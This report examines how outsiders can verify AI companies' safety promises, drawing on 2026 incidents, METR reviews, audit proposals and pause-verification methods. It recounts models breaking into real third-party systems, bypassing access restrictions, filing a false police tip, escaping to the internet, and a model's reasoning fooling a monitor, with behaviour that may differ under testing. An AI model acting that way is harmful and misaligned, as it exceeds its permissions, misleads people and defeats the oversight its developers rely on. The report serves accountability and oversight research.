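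Anthropic later went back to the raw transcripts and used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to scan every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 came from other work on the platforms.

Staff read all 62 of the last group and 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

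The search is reassuring, but it was weakest where Anthropic itself had identified a danger. A malicious applicant could have sought a red-teaming job, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that category. If 20 of the 378 had been harmful, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 18% of the time. The fact that the conversations were short is also only partly reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even one exchange with a model could help a group a lot if one specific problem was holding it back.

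The gap affected Anthropic's promise to apply ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 of the RSP allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users, but only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. On the feedback platforms, the vetting was often weak and the logging was off. If contractors count as users, Anthropic breached the promise for this traffic, and the earlier verdict of "kept" for May 2025 applies only to the models as Anthropic served them to customers. Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic called the gap a breach.

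Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered the feedback platforms, and the company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low. An honest mistake in a risk report doesn't break the promise to publish one, but it shows that a company can publish on time and still overlook a major failure. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

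It had some evidence for this. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an API key, a credential that gives direct access to models. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Mowshowitz describes another long-lasting failure from the August report, in which a misconfigured filter failed to remove material that Anthropic meant to exclude from the training data of several generations of models.

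### An incident that the first search missed

A company can also miss a failure it is looking for. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access they should not have had.

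Anthropic (2026) later explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR's upcoming investigation of the incidents. They contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The company found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

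In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents it had discovered in late September. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, bypassed access restrictions and submitted forms it should not have. In one case, a model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. These incidents don't contradict the result of the wider search, which concerned only incidents as serious as the first four, but they show how much that restriction excluded.

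These incidents did not clearly break any promise. Anthropic's August risk report did not include cyberattacks among its main threats, which Mowshowitz found odd. In its summary of the four break-ins, Anthropic called them serious but did not describe them as breaches of its policy. The incidents are better evidence of how well the company can detect failures. Its routine monitoring had found none of the four, and Anthropic began looking only after a rival's incident. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but these would have missed the most worrying case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the real internet as a simulation.

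Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After more experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its earlier claims had been too strong. A checker should therefore treat a company's first account of a failure as provisional.

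Outsiders also need enough evidence to test the company's reassurances. Anthropic claimed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the first three incidents. In a letter to the company, US congressman Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside could evaluate this claim because Anthropic was withholding the logs. Anthropic has released the transcript of the most worrying incident, which partly addresses his objection.

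### What a clean record proves

If a checker finds no breach by a company over several years, how strongly this suggests the company kept its commitments depends on how likely the checker was to find a breach if there was one.

Let *p* be the probability that the company breaches a commitment in a given commitment-year, meaning one commitment in force for one year. Let *d* be the probability that a breach becomes public. The chance that a breach both happens and becomes public in that commitment-year is *pd*, so the chance that nothing becomes public is 1 − *pd*. Over *n* independent commitment-years, the chance of a clean record is:

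(1 − *pd*)^*n*

Twelve commitments in force for five years make 60 commitment-years. If *p* is 5%, the company will breach its commitments three times on average. The table shows what a checker can expect to see.

| Chance that a breach becomes public (*d*) | Chance of a clean record | Chance that a clean record hides at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 94% |
| 30% | 40% | 89% |
| 60% | 16% | 71% |

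If only one breach in ten becomes public, a company that breaks its promises three times on average will usually appear to have kept them all. Even if outsiders learn of 60% of breaches, most companies with this breach rate and a clean public record will have at least one unreported breach.

A clean record is still some evidence in a company's favour. Suppose a checker thinks a company is equally likely to be careful, with a breach rate of 1%, or careless, with a rate of 5%. If *d* is 60%, a clean record raises the probability that the company is careful from 50% to about 81%. If *d* is 10%, it rises only to 56%. Better detection therefore makes a clean record much stronger evidence, which also benefits careful companies.

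The formula assumes that *p* and *d* are the same for every commitment and that nobody reports a breach that did not happen. Neither assumption is quite true. A missing report is easier to spot than a weak safeguard, so a checker should apply the formula separately to commitments about reports and commitments about safeguards.

The most important assumption is that promises are broken and discovered independently of one another. A company that breaks one promise may break others for the same reason, such as a rushed release or a poor tracking system. If the 60 commitment-years fall into six blocks of ten, and the promises in each block are broken and discovered together, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *pd*)^6. With *d* at 60%, that chance is 83%, compared with 16% under independence. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence that a company kept its promises if breaches share causes.

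The same fault can also cause a breach and hide it. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, one flag disabled both the safeguard and the logs that might have revealed the problem. A company that is careless about its promises may also be careless about monitoring, so the worst companies may be the least likely to be caught. In March 2026, the safeguard on those platforms had been off for ten months, but an outsider checking them would have found no public sign of trouble. Because detection takes time, the most recent year of any record deserves less confidence than earlier years.

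Nobody knows the values of *p* and *d*, but a second search can show roughly how much the first one missed. Anthropic's July search found three of the four serious break-ins now known, which suggests a detection rate of about 75%. Four cases are far too few for a precise estimate, and both searches may have missed the same kinds of break-in, since Anthropic ran both and relied on AI for each. The rate for outsiders working from public documents is probably much lower.

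### Why the most open company can look worst

Disclosure bias makes simple counts of known breaches misleading. Suppose Company A commits five breaches and publishes four of them itself, while Company B commits twenty, of which journalists uncover two. A table of known breaches would make A look twice as bad as B, although B broke its promises four times as often.

This problem could affect Anthropic's record, since most of the failures described above are public only because the company disclosed them. OpenAI has also disclosed serious incidents, including its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but not all of them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters made it public.

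A company can also report fewer breaches by not looking for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. If scorers lower a company's score for every breach it discloses, they give companies more reason not to look.

Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in Anthropic's August report, but he had not expected the company to reveal them. His opinion of Anthropic improved moderately as a result, provided it was not leaving out the worst. That condition matters because the company chooses what to publish. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents and published its review of part of the report. The review objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents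 about its models' behaviour, and suggested that the company could have published a less detailed account.

To correct for disclosure bias, a checker should first record whether the company, an employee, a journalist or an outside test revealed each breach. Comparisons between companies should then rely mainly on breaches that outsiders could have found at any of them, such as late system cards. Breaches that a company discloses itself still count in its own record, but they should not lower its rank against companies that disclose nothing.

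The checker can also estimate a company's total breaches, including hidden ones, by dividing the number of known breaches by the share likely to become public. If between 60% and 90% of Company A's breaches become public, its four known breaches suggest about four to seven in total. If between 5% and 20% of Company B's do, its two known breaches suggest 10 to 40. These ranges are rough, especially with so few cases, but they are less misleading than comparing four with two directly.

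Finally, the checker should ask what each company searched, how it searched and what it left out. "We found no breaches" is much stronger evidence from a company that has examined every platform than from one that has examined only its main product. Anthropic disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted that by mid-August 2026 no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so whether those companies' filters were running on their own feedback platforms "cannot be determined".

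## Reviews by outsiders with access to the company

A clean record is stronger evidence when somebody was in a position to notice a breach. Since 2025 several AI companies have shown outsiders confidential documents, unreleased models or internal data, and have let them question staff. What these outsiders can establish depends on which job they are doing:

- **Testing** measures what a model can do, or how well a safeguard withstands attack.
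- **Reviewing** judges whether the evidence supports a company's argument that its models are safe enough.
- **Auditing** checks whether the company did what its own policy required.

Only an audit directly checks whether a company kept its commitments. A harmless model doesn't show that the company followed the procedures it promised, and a company that followed them all can still underestimate a danger.

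Nearly all the published work by outsiders with access is testing or reviewing. METR, which has done the most, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, attacked the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses, and reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times. Its list of publications contains no audit of whether a company followed its safety policy.

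In a statement about its early work, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. When METR tested GPT-4, it had no access to the version OpenAI released and could not fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out hidden abilities. A confidentiality agreement covered the work, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's reports

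**October 2025.** *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report of this kind, written as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

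METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company had not trained the model to hide an ability. It asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

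METR had to trust Anthropic on several points. It had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one before publication. That person's account broadly matched the company's, but METR could not publish the answers. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

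Anthropic revised the report after a question from METR exposed an error. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR's draft review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue harmful goals without writing out any reasoning about them.

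The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published a separate review of each version and advised readers to use the review of the original.

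In May 2026, METR examined a claim in Anthropic's February risk report that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

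METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with this survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. Employees were also told that the survey would help rule ASL-4 in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage answers that understated the model's abilities.

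Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, but did not follow up with people whose answers implied less risk. Four of the five then chose the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The risk report nonetheless stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

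One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the overall risk estimate, but the public statement was wrong, and outsiders could not have discovered this from the published documents. Even METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but it found no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research, but AI might speed up progress dramatically well before it could do that. For example, if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, the dangers Anthropic described could still arise.

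METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of evidence from outside the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

The survey also matters for compliance. It was one of Anthropic's main inputs when the company decided in February that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, which meant that the duties tied to that threshold did not yet apply. Later evidence suggests that the decision was right, but at the time it relied partly on a survey that could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% one. METR did not assess whether Anthropic had followed its policy in making the decision.

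METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer. METR again published two reviews, one of the report as received and one that accounted for the expected corrections, and recommended the first. Publishing both is good practice because it lets a company correct its report without erasing the record of what was wrong. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions.

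METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report was much more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, so they accepted its facts without checking them. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

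The latest review, from November 2026, had by far the best access. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. It published one document on how quickly AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and another on the August risk report's claims about this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate that, since October 2025, the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

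METR also concluded that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This was the most serious criticism in any of the five reviews because it concerned the overall picture Anthropic had given the public.

The estimate still depended on Anthropic's own measurements. METR acknowledged that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR also reported that employees using the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would without AI. That figure came partly from informal polls, and the criticism METR made in May of surveys about how AI affects people's work also applies to it.

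Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. The review may have contributed to this announcement, although the company gave a different basis for its decision. Co-founder Sam McCandlish had also said on the day of the review that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

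In its March and May reviews, METR was more confident because a model had been in public use for weeks or months without a disaster. This is a reasonable way to estimate risk, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. These reviews therefore can't establish that the decision was justified when Anthropic made it. Models that a company uses only internally have no such record of public use.

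### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic changed its terms in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team of embedded evaluators (outside reviewers who work inside a company) from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors if made public, so independent experts should examine it and publish their conclusions.

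According to CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

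The exclusion of model architecture may matter more than it seems. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions including that the model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between the words it produced. If it did, its written reasoning would be a poor guide to what it was doing. An evaluator who cannot examine the architecture may still have to take the company's word that no such computation occurs.

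Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for different evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Until then, the company can block an outside assessment of the safeguards it had failed to apply on its human-feedback platforms.

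These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The conflict is hard to avoid because the details that reveal how dangerous a model is can also help a competitor build one.

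The day before the announcement, METR had proposed terms for such reviews: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly meet the one on openness. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, but encouragement is weaker than a right to interview them privately. CNA's account of the terms gives no deadline for publication, and a delay can make a critical finding much less useful even if the company has no veto.

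Judging by their announcements, other companies have given outsiders less access. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, and Sam Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI has also let outsiders do narrower work. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

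METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used it to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without authorisation. The pilot covered a single month, so it gave outsiders no continuing presence in any of the companies. All four have since pledged in the White House Accord to use an external auditor or evaluator, but an arrangement much weaker than METR's at Anthropic could satisfy that pledge.

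Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review. According to Mowshowitz, it could have done so for the August report but had not. Management invited the reviewers for the existing reviews, but the Trust could ask outsiders to examine a question that management would rather avoid. We can't know how well this power works until the Trust uses it.

### What a compliance audit would involve

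In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues describe how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety policy. They argue that such reviews would make companies more likely to comply and would give the public some assurance that they do. They also discuss the drawbacks, which include expense, damage to a company's reputation and the risk that confidential information leaks. A company would have to decide who conducts the review, what evidence the reviewer sees, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect its decisions, and when the review takes place. For each choice, the paper describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options, so a company can begin with a limited review.

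Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a broader system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors with extensive access to private information would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with outside standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors verify claims continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

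These levels would help readers interpret METR's reviews. In October 2025, METR relied on Anthropic to answer its questions honestly and had only one interview to check the answers. A review like this can uncover honest mistakes, as it did with the chain of thought, but it offers little protection against a company that tries to mislead.

Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views and not METR's, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the enthusiasm for auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the risk, companies could learn from each other's methods, and everyone could see whether an evaluator had been too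 friendly to the company.

Her argument is convincing for a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low". It has less force for many of the promises in safety policies, because an auditor doesn't need a science of AI risk to find out whether a filter was switched on. To check Anthropic's promise to apply ASL-3 safeguards, for example, an auditor could:

1. Take the version of the policy in force during the period.
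2. Use network and billing records to list every route by which people reached the model, without relying on the company's own list of products.
3. Choose some of these routes at random and send requests that the filters ought to block.
4. Check past logs to see whether the filters were running earlier in the period.
5. Report each failure and compare it with the exceptions in the policy.

The second step would have mattered most for Anthropic's feedback platforms. An auditor working from a complete list would have had a good chance of finding the gap there, which tests of only the public products would have missed because the filters on those products worked.

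An audit could also settle some questions that public evidence leaves open, such as whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of Astra. An auditor could take the relevant dates from OpenAI's internal records and publish them without revealing how the company trains its models.

### Questions to ask of a review

Readers should find out seven things about an outside review before relying on it. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic is a useful case because METR had very good access and the review was heavily redacted.

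| What to ask | METR's November 2026 review |
|---|---|
| **Scope:** What question did the reviewer answer? | Whether the August report described the risks from automated research accurately, not whether Anthropic had followed its policy |
| **Access:** What did the reviewer see, and for how long? | A private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews, over about 11 weeks |
| **Independence:** Who chose the reviewer, and can the company end the relationship? | Anthropic invited METR, which relies on companies' cooperation for this kind of work |
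| **Payment:** Who funds the work? | Donors; METR accepts no fee, but companies give it free use of their models |
| **Publication:** Can the company stop or delay the review? | METR published findings that were unfavourable to Anthropic |
| **Redactions:** What did the company remove, and can the reviewer say so? | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing |
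| **Follow-up:** Must the company respond? | Anthropic promised its own analysis, but no known duty required a reply to each finding |

Payment is the least worrying of these. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need any one company's money. Scripps News notes that, besides evaluations, METR uses its free model access for its own research and engineering, a benefit it might not want to lose. But continued access to confidential information is worth more to METR than this, and Anthropic controls that too. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An organisation whose main work requires the company's permission can't be fully independent operationally.

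The redactions limit the review more seriously. They kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of the acceleration and hid some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. They also hid its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, although whether anything will slow the acceleration is one of the most important questions in the assessment. McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

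The second of those reasons is a real safety concern, but the public cannot tell how much of the redacted text it applies to. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment on whether the redactions in its risk report were justified, and METR found that on balance they were. Publishing the same kind of judgement for each category of redaction would have been valuable in November.

Readers can be fairly confident in METR's finding that the public report understated the acceleration. METR had seen both versions of the report and the data behind them, and it had more to lose than to gain by criticising a company it depends on for access. The figure of 1.9 deserves less confidence because outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Neither finding shows whether Anthropic kept its commitments, so a company would be wrong to cite the review as proof of compliance.

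### Can six people audit a large laboratory?

When Anthropic announced the arrangement, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would inevitably leave some areas unexamined.

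Six people cannot certify that a company kept all its promises, but they can find breaches, which takes far less work. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

A small team that checks a random sample of a company's systems is likely to find a widespread failure but miss an isolated one. Suppose a company has 200 internal systems that should all have a certain safeguard, and the team checks 30 of them at random. If ten systems lack the safeguard, the team has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one lacks it, the chance is 15%.

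A team that stays inside the company improves these odds. If it draws a new sample of 30 every three months and the single faulty system remains unrepaired, the chance of finding it within a year rises to about 48%. A permanent team can also learn about systems that nobody thought to list originally, and employees have time to decide whether to trust the team. Preparing for a review can also uncover problems, as when Anthropic discovered the fourth of its break-ins while gathering transcripts for METR.

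None of this helps if the team never looks at the relevant systems, or if the company decides which ones the team sees. The evaluators should choose their own samples and report which areas they did not examine. METR has committed to part of this, saying in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report would openly describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which outsiders can check by counting them.

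## Confirming that a promised pause or delay took place

A company that keeps a promise to wait leaves almost no public evidence of it, because from outside it looks the same as a company that had nothing ready to start. The table lists eight pauses, delays and waiting periods that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. Nearly all the dates and reasons come from the companies themselves.

### The pauses of 2026

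| Company | What it held back | Dates | Stated reason | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Danger from public access | Ended |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Safety, after the Hugging Face break-in | Ended; the largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
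| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Summer | Its models' break-ins during tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model had reached the internet | Ended after 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns | OpenAI shelved the planned October release |
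| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January 2027 | Security of the weights, and alignment | Anthropic may extend it in January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough | Lasts until Anthropic improves them |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days after training | A first step towards limiting how fast AI improves AI | An experiment |

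OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level may have required part of the August pause, but its connection to the September pause is less clear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The escape suggests that the safeguards weren't working, but the halt clause depends on whether OpenAI has specified a standard, so OpenAI probably paused more work than the clause required. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI rated that model High or Critical and judged its safeguards insufficient, its framework already ruled out a release.

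No published promise clearly required Anthropic's summer pause, which NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes as a response to the break-ins. The same is true of the three measures that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called voluntary. In February, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause. The narrower duties to delay that remain in its policy do not clearly apply while, as Amodei wrote, US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. On that reading, Anthropic did more than it had led investors to expect.

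Some news reports confused the two November measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said that the company was pausing the release of its latest model. The six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The hold on releases is separate and has no fixed length. Its starting date is unclear. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei wrote that it had "recently paused" such releases. Either the hold began after 9 November or it didn't cover those two models. Anyone checking the pause needs to know which before judging later releases.

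### What outsiders can observe

Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect. Anyone can see if Anthropic puts a new frontier model on general release without first announcing better classifiers. But a model that doesn't appear may have been finished and held back, or it may be late or disappointing. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a 2024 case in which Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Opus for later that year and then removed the date from its website. Bloomberg reported that the model had fallen behind schedule. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model was finished and worked well, and that Anthropic was using it privately to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The missing release fitted both accounts. If SemiAnalysis was right, an unreleased model still sped up Anthropic's work, so a pause on releases need not slow development.

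Employees see more than outsiders, and a company would struggle to hide a large pretraining run from them because it occupies many engineers for weeks. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible for a full run, but fewer people know why a date moved, and an engineer on one team may be unable to tell whether a job on another cluster is an experiment or the start of the next model.

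METR's embedded evaluators are in a better position, because their access may well extend to training schedules. They may also have been there at the right time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of the whole announcement, reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had decided on a delay by 26 October, when it filed its prospectus. If METR saw a schedule with a November date, it could confirm that now.

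The most direct evidence is in the records of the software that assigns chips to jobs, which show when each job started, how many chips it used and for how long. A frontier pretraining run stands out because it can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to the prospectus as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Smaller jobs are harder to interpret. Rojas reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The company also labels its own jobs, so the first part of a real run could appear in the records as an experiment.

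A checker can still calculate the most a company could have hidden this way. Suppose training the next model takes 100,000 chips for 60 days, or 6 million chip-days, and the company's smaller experiments constantly use 10,000 chips. Over six weeks, the experiments use 420,000 chip-days. Even if all of them were secretly part of training the next model, the company completed at most 7% of that training. This calculation only works if the records cover all the company's chips.

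Power use is a rougher check that doesn't depend on the company's records. If each of those 100,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster uses 150 megawatts, and leaving it idle would show clearly on the site's electricity meter. But most companies would instead use the chips to serve customers or train existing models further, and power use would barely change.

Detailed power readings can help distinguish training from serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step day and night, so their power draw stays high with brief, synchronised dips. Demand from customers rises and falls with their working day. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Outsiders would also need readings from the operator of each site, and a cloud company's data centre may serve many clients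 at once.

Researchers have proposed building the check into the chips. Each chip would count its operations and its exchanges of data with other chips, then sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. An outsider could confirm which chip produced a record and that nobody had altered it. Heavy, constant data traffic among thousands of chips would suggest pretraining, while serving customers needs much less communication between distant chips. The record would show only the amount and pattern of the work, not which model the chips were training.

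Signed training logs could help outsiders check whether a promised pause took place. At regular intervals during training, the developer would record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and of the data it was about to use. A verifier could later repeat the training from one interval and check that the result matched the next recorded fingerprint. This would show that a logged run was what the developer claimed, but a developer could leave a secret run out of the log. To rule that out, the verifier would need a full list of the company's chips and would have to check that the logged runs account for all the computing those chips did.

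These methods don't help much if the important progress comes from work the pause doesn't cover. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned AI laws largely assumed that better models come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A company could therefore prove that it had paused pretraining and still improve its models quickly.

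### Checking Anthropic's move from November to January

Amodei made two factual claims about the delay: pretraining of the next model would not begin before January, and it would otherwise have begun in November. To test the first, a reviewer with access to Anthropic could take these steps:

1. Agree in advance on what counts as starting, for example the first training step on any weights that end up in the next frontier model. Otherwise Anthropic could call a December run a trial and then build on it in January.
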